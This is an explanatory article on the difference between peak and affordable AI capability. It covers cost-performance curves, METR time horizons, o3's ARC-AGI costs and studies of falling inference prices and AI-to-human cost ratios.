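# Peak and affordable AI capability in forecasts of risk and automation

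## What do peak and affordable capability mean?

How well an artificial intelligence (AI) model does a task depends partly on how much its user spends on running it. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and every token costs money to generate. On hard tasks, a model usually does better when it generates more tokens, because it can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and pick one. An agent, which is a model that uses software tools step by step, can also take more steps. *Inference cost* is the cost of running a trained model on a task, as opposed to training it.

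AI capability at a given date can therefore mean two things. *Peak capability* is the best result a model or system reaches when spending on the task has no limit. *Affordable capability* is the best result within a stated budget. Record scores in the news are usually near the peak, while a firm choosing software cares about what AI can do within its own budget. A forecast that confuses the two can be wrong by years.

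### The cost-performance curve

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows the usual pattern of costs rising much faster than the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, charted how far several models got on software tasks as spending rose. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, takes hourly costs from that chart. They imply that GPT-5 costs about $10 to run on a task that takes a skilled person 45 minutes and about $240 on one that takes two hours, with a 50% success rate in both cases. The cost is therefore about 25 times higher for a task less than three times as long. METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, and Ord suspects they are several times too high. Correcting such an error would lower every cost on the curve by the same factor without changing the curve's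 shape.

A line that plots results against spending in this way is a *cost-performance curve*. It is steep at first, when, in Ord's reading, the length of task that a model can handle grows faster than the money spent on it. Returns then diminish until the line reaches a *plateau*, where more spending brings almost no improvement. The start of the plateau is a matter of convention, and Ord puts it at the point where 10% more money lengthens the tasks by only 1%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which tracks scores on a set of puzzle tests, has lines of the same form. Each line joins one model's results at several levels of reasoning effort and typically flattens as the effort rises. By contrast, the human line on METR's chart is nearly straight, because an engineer charges about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task.

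### Definitions and notation

Write f(m, x) for the result that model m reaches when its user spends x dollars per task on running it. Many models are available at any date t, and a buyer can choose among them. Affordable capability at budget b is then

C(b, t) = the highest f(m, x) over all models m available at date t and all x up to b.

On a graph, C(b, t) is the upper edge of all the models' curves laid over one another. Peak capability is the height at which that edge finally goes flat, C(∞, t). The same graph read sideways gives the *price at fixed capability*, the lowest cost at date t of reaching a stated score c:

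P(c, t) = the smallest x for which some model m available at date t has f(m, x) of at least c.

The two functions contain the same information, since C(b, t) is at least c exactly when P(c, t) is at most b. A score above the peak has no price, because it can't be reached on any budget.

An invented example with two models and three budgets shows why the budget has to come first.

| Model | $0.10 a task | $1 a task | $100 a task |
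| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Large | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Suppose that both models have reached their plateaus by $100. Small is the better model at budgets of $0.10 and $1, and Large is far better at $100. Affordable capability is therefore 40% at $0.10, 55% at $1 and 85% at $100. Peak capability is also 85%, and $100 is the smallest budget in the table that reaches it.

Suppose that over the next year someone releases a model that scores 85% for $1. Affordable capability at $1 rises by 30 points and the price of an 85% score falls a hundredfold, but peak capability stays the same. If the new model instead scores 95% for $10,000 and is useless below $100, peak capability rises by 10 points and affordable capability at $1 doesn't change.

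Real models can have equal peak scores but different prices. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score of 53 on its general index at their maximum settings. Astra cost $3.26 a task and Fable 5.1 $7.63. A buyer with a limit of $5 a task could have gotten that score from Astra but not from Fable 5.1.

Researchers use both readings of the graph. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the price of a fixed score, then the score available at a fixed price. They found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the newest leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 13 a year.

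Any measurement of peak capability is a lower bound, because budgets are finite and there is more than one way to spend them. A model that no longer gains from longer reasoning may still gain from better tools, or from making a thousand attempts and choosing well among them. An evaluator's work to find such gains, through prompts, tools and spending, is called *elicitation*. Poor elicitation makes the peak look lower than it is.

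Prices are also an imperfect measure of what a computation costs, because they include the seller's margin. The same computation can be cheaper for the company that owns the model. Gundlach and colleagues partly address this by separately analyzing *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. Competition between hosts should keep the price of those models near the cost of the chips.

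### Whose budget?

The simplest budget is a dollar amount per task. It suits a user with many similar tasks, such as a company that answers customers' questions and knows what each answer is worth. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the puzzle tests, takes a similar approach in its contest, which tightly limits computing. The winning entry in 2025 solved 24% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

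A fixed budget works badly when tasks differ in size, because $10 is a lot for five minutes' work but very little for a week's. An employer choosing between a person and a machine does better to set the budget as a share of what the person would cost. The relevant quantity is the *cost ratio*, the inference cost of a task divided by the cost of paying a person to do it. At $120 an hour, the rate on METR's chart, a 10% limit allows $1 for the five-minute task and $480 for a 40-hour week. People disagree about whether the leading models are getting cheaper or more expensive by this measure, and Ord's reading of the chart is one side of the argument.

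Some work has no natural end because the result can always be improved. For such work, METR (2026) defines the *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which an AI agent and human labour produce the same improvement. If the agent makes fast progress at first and then levels off, it achieves more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

The third option is a limit on total spending, which suits an actor with a fixed budget and a goal, such as a laboratory, a government or a criminal group. An actor that spreads B dollars evenly over n tasks can spend B/n on each, so the affordable capability is C(B/n, t). ARC Prize's leaderboard, for example, lists only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which is $100 per puzzle over 100 puzzles. Somebody who needed to solve only one puzzle could spend all $10,000 on it, and might get close to peak capability on a budget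 that looks modest.

### The time horizon

Percentage scores are hard to compare across tests, and they stop at 100. Many forecasts therefore use the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

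A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, METR gave 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

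Whether METR's figures measure peak or affordable capability depends on how much METR lets the agents spend. When Ord asked METR for its costs, it replied that the headline figures are meant to show the best performance attainable with a model, regardless of cost. METR runs each agent until its performance stops rising, and often continues well past that point to be sure it has reached a plateau. This is a sensible way to find the plateau's height, but the total bill is a poor guide to how much money was needed to reach it, since METR sometimes spends just enough and sometimes many times more.

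The headline time horizon is thus close to a peak measure, but it falls somewhat short of one for two reasons. First, METR limits tokens and time. It checks afterwards whether the model had enough, and it may have stopped GPT-5 too early. Second, METR runs each task six times and measures how often the agent succeeds. A user who could recognise a correct answer could run a hundred *copies* of the model (running instances that can work in parallel) and keep a correct answer if any copy produced one. On tasks that a model solves only occasionally, this user would beat the published figure.

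### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

The best-known case of a costly peak is from December 2024, when OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its reasoning model o3. The puzzles in the test, ARC-AGI-1, are easy for people but had been very hard for language models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model earlier that year, scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs on 100 private puzzles.

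| | Cheaper run | Costlier run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle (current estimate) | $26 | $4,560 |

Dividing the token counts by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so the costlier run made more attempts of about the same length. The first $26 bought about 76 percentage points, and the next $4,500 or so bought 12. Those 12 points roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%, so how flat the curve looks depends partly on whether one counts successes or failures.

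The estimated price per task has changed, although the amount of computing has not. OpenAI had set no price for o3 at the time. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) picked out two figures that allowed a rough estimate: the cheaper run cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, and the costlier mode used 172 times as much computing. Together they give the figure of about $3,000 a task that became attached to the result. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize raised its estimate to possibly $30,000 in spring 2025. The current figure of $4,560 applies the later price of a related model, o3-pro.

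Customers could not buy this peak capability. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less computing power, and scored 53% at its medium setting. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so the cost ratio was about 5 even for the cheaper preview run and about 900 for the costlier one. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

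Nineteen months later, a similar score cost far less. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) lists a Chinese model dated 31 July 2026 that scores 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.02 a task. That is about 228,000 times less than o3's costlier run, and the cost ratio is now 1 to 250. But a factor of about 175 in that drop comes from the gap between o3's own two runs, which is the price of pushing one model far along its plateau. Compared with o3's $26 run, the new model costs about 1,300 times less and scores higher. Later models were also probably trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so the fall in cost on this test may overstate the fall on fresh problems.

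The peak score had much less room to rise. The best models on ARC Prize's *Results* page in November 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, score 98.5%, 11 points above o3's costlier run. The record score on this test therefore rose modestly, while the price per puzzle fell from about 900 times the cost of paying a person to two cents, compared with $5 for the person.

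### Four forecasts

Which of these observers was better placed depends on what they were trying to predict. One common forecast is when employers will hand a given kind of work to AI. Another concerns AI research itself, where the buyers are rich laboratories that may still want to run a very large number of copies at once. Forecasters of misuse have to guess how much malicious users can spend, because those users' budgets aren't public. And before a developer releases a model, somebody has to judge whether it could be dangerous at all, and so has to decide how much to spend on evaluating it.

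## How fast is each curve moving?

Each of these forecasts needs a rate of change as well as a starting point. Most evidence on peak capability comes from METR's time horizons, and most evidence on affordable capability comes from studies of the cost of reaching a given test score. Both measures have been improving roughly tenfold a year, but the similarity doesn't mean much because one is in hours of human work and the other is in dollars.

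### The peak

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with answers that METR can check. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than METR's rate, but the two end points come from different sets of tasks.

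*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, put the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. METR's November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

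The research group Epoch AI attributes the change of pace to reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. Its paper *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other.

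The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, where Epoch AI found no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so it is closer than the other three to a test on a limited budget. The speed-up at the peak may therefore have come from spending more per task. Another possible explanation, offered by Epoch AI, is that laboratories have not trained their models for such a restricted setting. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

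Spending must account for some of the peak's rise, because METR lets its agents run until they stop improving and newer models can use more tokens. Leading models are now expensive to run even on ordinary tests. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task when it took first place on Artificial Analysis's general index in November 2026. It generated 275 million tokens, almost four times the median for its competitors. Each task cost more than three times as much as it had with Fable 5.1 in September, but Artificial Analysis changed the index in between, so the comparison is rough.

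### The price of a fixed score

Roodman estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports an average fall of 47% a quarter, which compounds to that annual rate. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

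Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. A reasoning model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. (They call it o3, but the model released that day was the smaller o3-mini.) Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The cost fell more than 80-fold a year, so the example is far from typical.

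The price of a given level of performance falls fastest at first. When a model first reaches that level, the price is falling at a rate of about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slowed steadily between those two points, the price would fall about 350-fold over the two years, compared with 169-fold at a constant rate of 13-fold a year.

Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The shape of the cost-performance curve may also help explain the early price drop. The first model to reach a new score often does so near the plateau of its curve, as o3 did on ARC-AGI-1. A somewhat better model can reach the same score on the steep part of its own curve, at a small fraction of the cost. If so, much of the early drop comes from abandoning a very inefficient way of getting the result.

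Costs can also stall for long periods, which the averages don't show. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A forecast that applied the 13-fold rate to FrontierMath in early 2025 would have been badly wrong for about a year.

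### Progress with and without extra spending

Roodman's study does not show how much scores improve for a buyer with a fixed budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this directly and give their own figures for the fall in prices.

The researchers calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest token price on the market at the time. The prices come from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis's website and run from April 2024 to November 2025. A model whose price changed appears once for each price. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, which has the most data (138 prices for 93 models); OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems; and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, which has only 21 prices for 19 models.

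Their first regression estimates how the price of a fixed score changes:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

Here t is time in years, and β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of price among models with the same score. The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Points get harder to gain near 100%, so the logit scale counts a rise from 73% to 88% as one unit, the same as a rise from 50% to 73%.

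The main results cover only models on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning no earlier model was both cheaper and better. A buyer who cared only about price and score would consider only these models.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, frontier | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
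| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues' range of 5 to 10 is a rounded summary of the second column. The software result is very weak because it is based on 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall.

For progress on a fixed budget, they turned the problem round and compared two regressions that explain the score. One has only time on the right-hand side, and the other adds the price of running the benchmark:

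logit(score) = α + β · t + error

logit(score) = α + β′ · t + γ · log(price) + error

The coefficient β measures how fast scores rose among models on the frontier, regardless of cost, and β′ measures how fast scores rose among models that cost the same. If β′ is much smaller than β, much of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending.

| Benchmark | β, price ignored | β′, price fixed | Reduction |
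| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |

On GPQA Diamond, a score of 50% would rise to about 79% in a year at the first rate and to about 66% at the second. Roughly half of the progress, measured in logits, is associated with higher spending. On the other two benchmarks, most of the progress remains when the price is held fixed. The lag between budgets is especially short on AIME, where a model costing $0.10 could do about as well as a $1 model had done three months earlier.

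On GPQA Diamond, spending ten times as much gained a buyer 0.57 logits (γ), and waiting a year gained slightly more, 0.68 (β′). This reading of γ assumes that the logarithm of price is to base 10, the only base at which the published coefficients agree with one another. Waiting a year also gained more than spending ten times as much on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

The figure of one half is tentative. It describes the whole Pareto frontier, which includes many small and cheap models. When Gundlach and colleagues look only at models that set a new record on GPQA Diamond, β stays at 1.00 after they control for price. But there are only seven of those models, too few to separate the effect of money from the effect of time with any confidence. On AIME, with five record-setting models, progress even looks faster after the control. The regressions also can't show that spending caused the higher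 scores, because expensive models differ from cheap ones in other ways, including how much their developers spent on training them.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ because mathematics and software gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model. But it may well raise that cost indirectly. Ord has argued that reinforcement learning unlocks new tasks largely by teaching models to make productive use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, makes the same point, though it is otherwise more optimistic than Ord about costs. If so, the training that makes a model more capable also makes it more expensive to run, because longer outputs cost more to generate.

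### Cheaper scores and more expensive records

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This is compatible with falling prices for any given score, because the best model keeps changing. In an example from the paper, the price of inference falls tenfold, but a 1% improvement in the record takes a hundred times as much inference. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did, even though the old score can now be reached for a tenth of its former price.

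So bills rise for a buyer who always wants the best model and fall for one with a fixed need. Epoch AI concludes that the burden of high inference costs may not last, since any capability that is expensive today should soon be cheap. That is right about any particular capability, but it doesn't help a buyer who always needs the newest one. It also doesn't settle whether the newest capability is becoming expensive compared with human workers, which depends on how much human work the model can replace.

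Across all the models in the dataset, not only the record holders, the typical cost of running a whole benchmark also stayed flat or rose. Developers used the savings to offer larger models that reason for longer.

### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of how fast prices are falling range from about 5-fold to 900-fold a year. The highest comes from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), in which Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year.

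These prices are per token, not per question. This mattered little when models answered immediately, but a reasoning model may generate many times as many tokens as an older model on the same question. If its tokens cost half as much but it uses ten times as many, each answer costs five times as much. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimates are so much lower.

The top of the range also depends on very little data. It appears to come from GPT-4o's May 2024 score on GPQA Diamond, for which Epoch AI has data on four models over seven months. In that time the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. The drop becomes several hundredfold only when extrapolated to a full year. Epoch AI noted that the fastest drops were recent and might not persist. Gundlach and colleagues had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

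The measured rate of price decline also depends on the score chosen. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Models had reached the highest band most recently, so this fits Roodman's finding that prices fall fastest when a level is new. A study that tracks the price of recently reached scores will therefore report a much faster decline than one that tracks older ones.

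Some of the remaining spread arises because the estimates cover different dates. Gundlach and colleagues' data end in November 2025, while Roodman's run into 2026. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 analysis by a neuroscience software company, puts the fall over the previous year at about 30-fold and describes it as accelerating. It uses Artificial Analysis's cost per task, which includes the extra tokens that reasoning models need.

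Statistical method may also explain part of the gap between Gundlach's 5-fold annual price decline for GPQA Diamond and Roodman's overall 13-fold. Gundlach's last regression, which includes a term for price, also implies a rate of decline. In that regression, a year of progress adds 0.68 logits and a tenfold increase in spending adds 0.57, so a year of progress offsets a cut in spending of 0.68/0.57, or about 1.2 factors of ten. That is a 16-fold fall in price, compared with the earlier estimate of 5.3-fold from the same 53 data points. For AIME, the same calculation gives 29-fold, compared with 11.7-fold.

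Both answers are valid. They differ because least squares attributes all the scatter in the data to the variable on the left of the equation, which was price in the first case and the score in the second. When both variables are noisy, the true rate usually lies somewhere in between. On this reading, the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Roodman hardly conflict, and about 10-fold a year is a reasonable average. However, the early rates of 30-fold to 75-fold a year are probably a better guide for a capability that a model has only just reached, and about 5-fold a year for one that is two years old.

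### From price to cost

All these studies track prices, which can fall because computation gets cheaper or because sellers accept smaller margins. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an earlier analysis of the same kind of data, points to the spring of 2024, when cheap new open models may have forced the owners of closed models to lower their prices.

Competition keeps the prices of open-weight models close to cost, so Gundlach and colleagues use them to estimate how much of the overall fall in prices comes from shrinking margins. On the Pareto frontier, the price of a given score from open models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. The difference between these rates and the overall rates is their estimate of the effect of shrinking margins. It is small on GPQA Diamond, where the overall fall was 5.3-fold a year, but on AIME it is a factor of 2.5 a year.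 After removing the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year, they are left with a factor of about 3, which they attribute to algorithmic progress in a broad sense, including better training data and designs that use only part of the model for each token.

A fall in underlying cost of about 5-fold a year is thus a more cautious figure than 13-fold for anyone who pays costs rather than prices, such as a laboratory running its own models. But including open models that are not on the frontier shrinks the decline on GPQA Diamond to 1.2-fold a year, with an interval that includes no decline. Gundlach and colleagues think this happens because many developers aim for speed or other abilities rather than the cheapest possible score on a science exam.

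Sellers can also charge less than a computation costs them. In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall in prices came from investors funding AI companies' losses, and expected the curve to be much flatter with those losses included. A subsidy lowers prices, but it makes them fall faster only if it keeps growing as a share of cost. If sellers went from breaking even to charging half of what they spend, prices would halve once, which is a small part of a 13-fold fall, and the effect could not easily repeat every year. The greater danger for a forecast is that the subsidy ends, in which case prices could stall or rise for a time while costs kept falling.

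### Tests and real work

The price studies count a task as done when the model answers a test question correctly. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, signing as Mira, objected that the cost of finished work also includes failed attempts, the software around the model, checking, and a person to approve the result. If the cost of checking stays the same, cheaper inference makes less and less difference to the total. With $1 of inference and $4 of checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of inference reduces the bill from $5 to about $4.08.

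Peak measures have a similar problem. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, which are easy to score. They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

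Epoch AI found the same gap when it tested six models on its own staff's work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them lead its general index of capability.

It is harder to tell whether AI's performance on real work is improving more slowly than its test scores or only started lower. A constant gap would delay a forecast by a fixed number of months, but a growing gap would mean the forecast's growth rate is too high. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing. He compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons that other people have extrapolated from METR's chart, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's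 horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. That growth comparison covers only four months, and Naam is testing extrapolations, not METR's own measurements. Even so, his results are a reason to apply the tenfold yearly rate only to tasks that a computer can check, and to expect slower progress on work that a person has to judge.

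## Are AI agents getting dearer relative to the people they replace?

The most capable models cost more to run each year. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, whose team spends far more on computing than on its staff. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. That would pay about 24 engineers for an eight-hour day at $120 an hour.

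Bills like these leave out how much work the agents did, so they don't show whether agents are expensive. The agents cost a tenth as much as people if they did the work of 240 engineers that day, but twice as much if they did the work of 12. If the ratio of agents' cost to people's for the same work rises as agents take on longer tasks, new capabilities will arrive at prices few employers would pay, and forecasts of automation based on METR's time horizons will be too early. In December 2025 Ord argued that the ratio was probably rising. In a 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, the ratio was flat, at about 3%.

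### Hourly costs on METR's chart

Ord measures an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% time horizon divided by the time the task takes a person. Dividing the hourly cost by a person's hourly wage gives the cost ratio. If horizons triple in a year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen. Ord had some reason to suspect that cost was growing faster. He estimates that over seven years models grew 4,000-fold in size and the tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold, though large gains in efficiency offset part of the resulting rise in cost.

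METR's total spending was no use for this purpose, so Ord turned to METR's chart of time horizon against spending, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. Write h for the horizon that a model reaches on a budget of x dollars a task. A constant hourly cost r means that x = r · h, so

log h = log x − log r

On the chart this is a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs lie further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the line that just touches the model's curve. He calls the point where they touch the *sweet spot*. It is where x/h is smallest, so it gives the model's cheapest hourly cost. The curve also has a slope of 1 there, which means that 10% more money buys tasks about 10% longer. (Ord says that diminishing marginal returns set in exactly at this point. On an S-shaped curve they actually set in a little earlier, and it is the average return that peaks at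 the sweet spot. This doesn't affect the figures.)

His other landmark is the *saturation point*, the start of the plateau, where hourly costs are much higher than at the sweet spot.

| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of plateau) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (full horizon of 1.5 hours) |

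By these figures, a 90-minute task costs $525 with o3 and $180 with an engineer at $120 an hour, and o3 fails half the time.

Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend depends partly on increases in spending that can't continue. New capabilities would at first be too expensive for practical use, until prices fell. Ord concluded that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

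Ord acknowledged weaknesses in the data. The chart covers only a few models, and not a representative set. Some models give no answer until the last moment, so their curves jump at the end, which makes it hard to tell where the plateau begins. The most expensive points are for o3 and GPT-5, whose prices METR estimated from those of an older model, o1. Ord also plotted hourly cost against horizon rather than release date, and fitted no trend line. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest. This suggests that the estimated prices were too high, although the link between horizon and cost remains. In February 2026, replying to readers in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord called his result "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

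### Larger tasks and heavier spending

The cost per task can rise for two reasons, as Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Greenblatt uses the term *inference scaling* only for the second.

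Suppose that last year's best model completed one-hour tasks for $4 each and this year's completes four-hour tasks for $16 each. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, the agent costs 3.3% as much as the engineer in both years. If the four-hour tasks cost $160 each instead, that ratio rises to 33%, and another tenfold increase would make the agent more expensive than the engineer. Agents can keep taking on longer tasks without becoming less competitive as long as their cost per task grows no faster than the engineer's.

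Greenblatt expects a model's curve to start out like the human one, where twice the money buys tasks about twice as long, and then to level off. For a better model, this proportional part of the curve lasts longer. In fields where answers are easy to check, the curve may also have a long middle stretch where doubling the horizon takes eight times the computing, so the ratio of AI cost to human cost quadruples with each doubling. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models handling larger tasks at about the same cost ratio, with exceptions such as AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

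The charts behind this argument use invented data, so they illustrate the claim but are not evidence for it. The distinction also doesn't refute Ord, who had already divided costs by human working time. The disagreement is over whether the cost ratio at the horizon has risen.

The questions on GPQA Diamond don't get longer from year to year, so the cost of having a person answer them stays about the same. Gundlach and colleagues associate half the progress on that exam with higher spending, so AI's cost rose relative to a person's. The score o3 got from 1,024 attempts at each ARC-AGI puzzle also reflects a rise in that ratio. METR's time horizons are harder to interpret because the tasks get longer as the cost of running the AI rises. One reader of Greenblatt's post suggested checking directly whether inference costs are doubling faster than horizons.

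### The cost ratio, run by run

A reanalysis of METR's public data, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, comes close to that check. The data include the number of tokens used in most runs and what it would cost to have a person do each task. The reanalysis multiplies the tokens by the model's average price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, and divides the result by the human cost. It then finds each model's median cost ratio across successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon.

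For recent leading models, the median ratio of AI cost to human cost is about 3%, or $3.60 for an hour of work that costs $120 with a person. The ratio shows no upward trend across successive models, even though their time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Using a narrower or wider range of task lengths makes little difference. Among successful runs, the ratio is lower on longer tasks, probably because the long tasks that models complete tend to be the cheap ones.

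The reanalysis also measures affordable capability directly. It sets a limit on the cost ratio and defines the *affordable time horizon* as the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within that limit. For a task of length L,

P(success within the limit) = P(success) × P(cost within the limit, given success)

As tasks get longer, the chance of success falls but the chance that a successful run is cheap enough rises, so each factor has its own logistic curve.

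Since 2024, the affordable horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months (about 12- to 16-fold a year), whether spending is unlimited or capped at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of the human cost. With a required success rate of 80%, it has doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

A tight cost limit still shortens the horizon. A limit of one thirty-second, or 3.1%, is close to the median cost ratio, so about half of a typical recent model's successes near its horizon would exceed it. By definition, a model has a 50% chance of success at its horizon, so its chance of succeeding within the limit is about 25%. The affordable horizon must therefore be shorter than the ordinary one, though for Claude Opus 4 the reduction was modest. If both horizons double every three months, a buyer whose affordable horizon is half the ordinary one stays three months behind, rather than falling further behind as Ord had expected.

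Some models drop out of the calculation at the strictest cost limits. This is reasonable for a measure of affordable capability, since a buyer with little money wouldn't choose them, but it leaves fewer data points for estimating the trend.

### Why the two methods disagree

The reanalysis found that GPT-5 completes tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29. By Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. Both figures can be correct, because the first is the cost of a successful run and the second is a spending limit.

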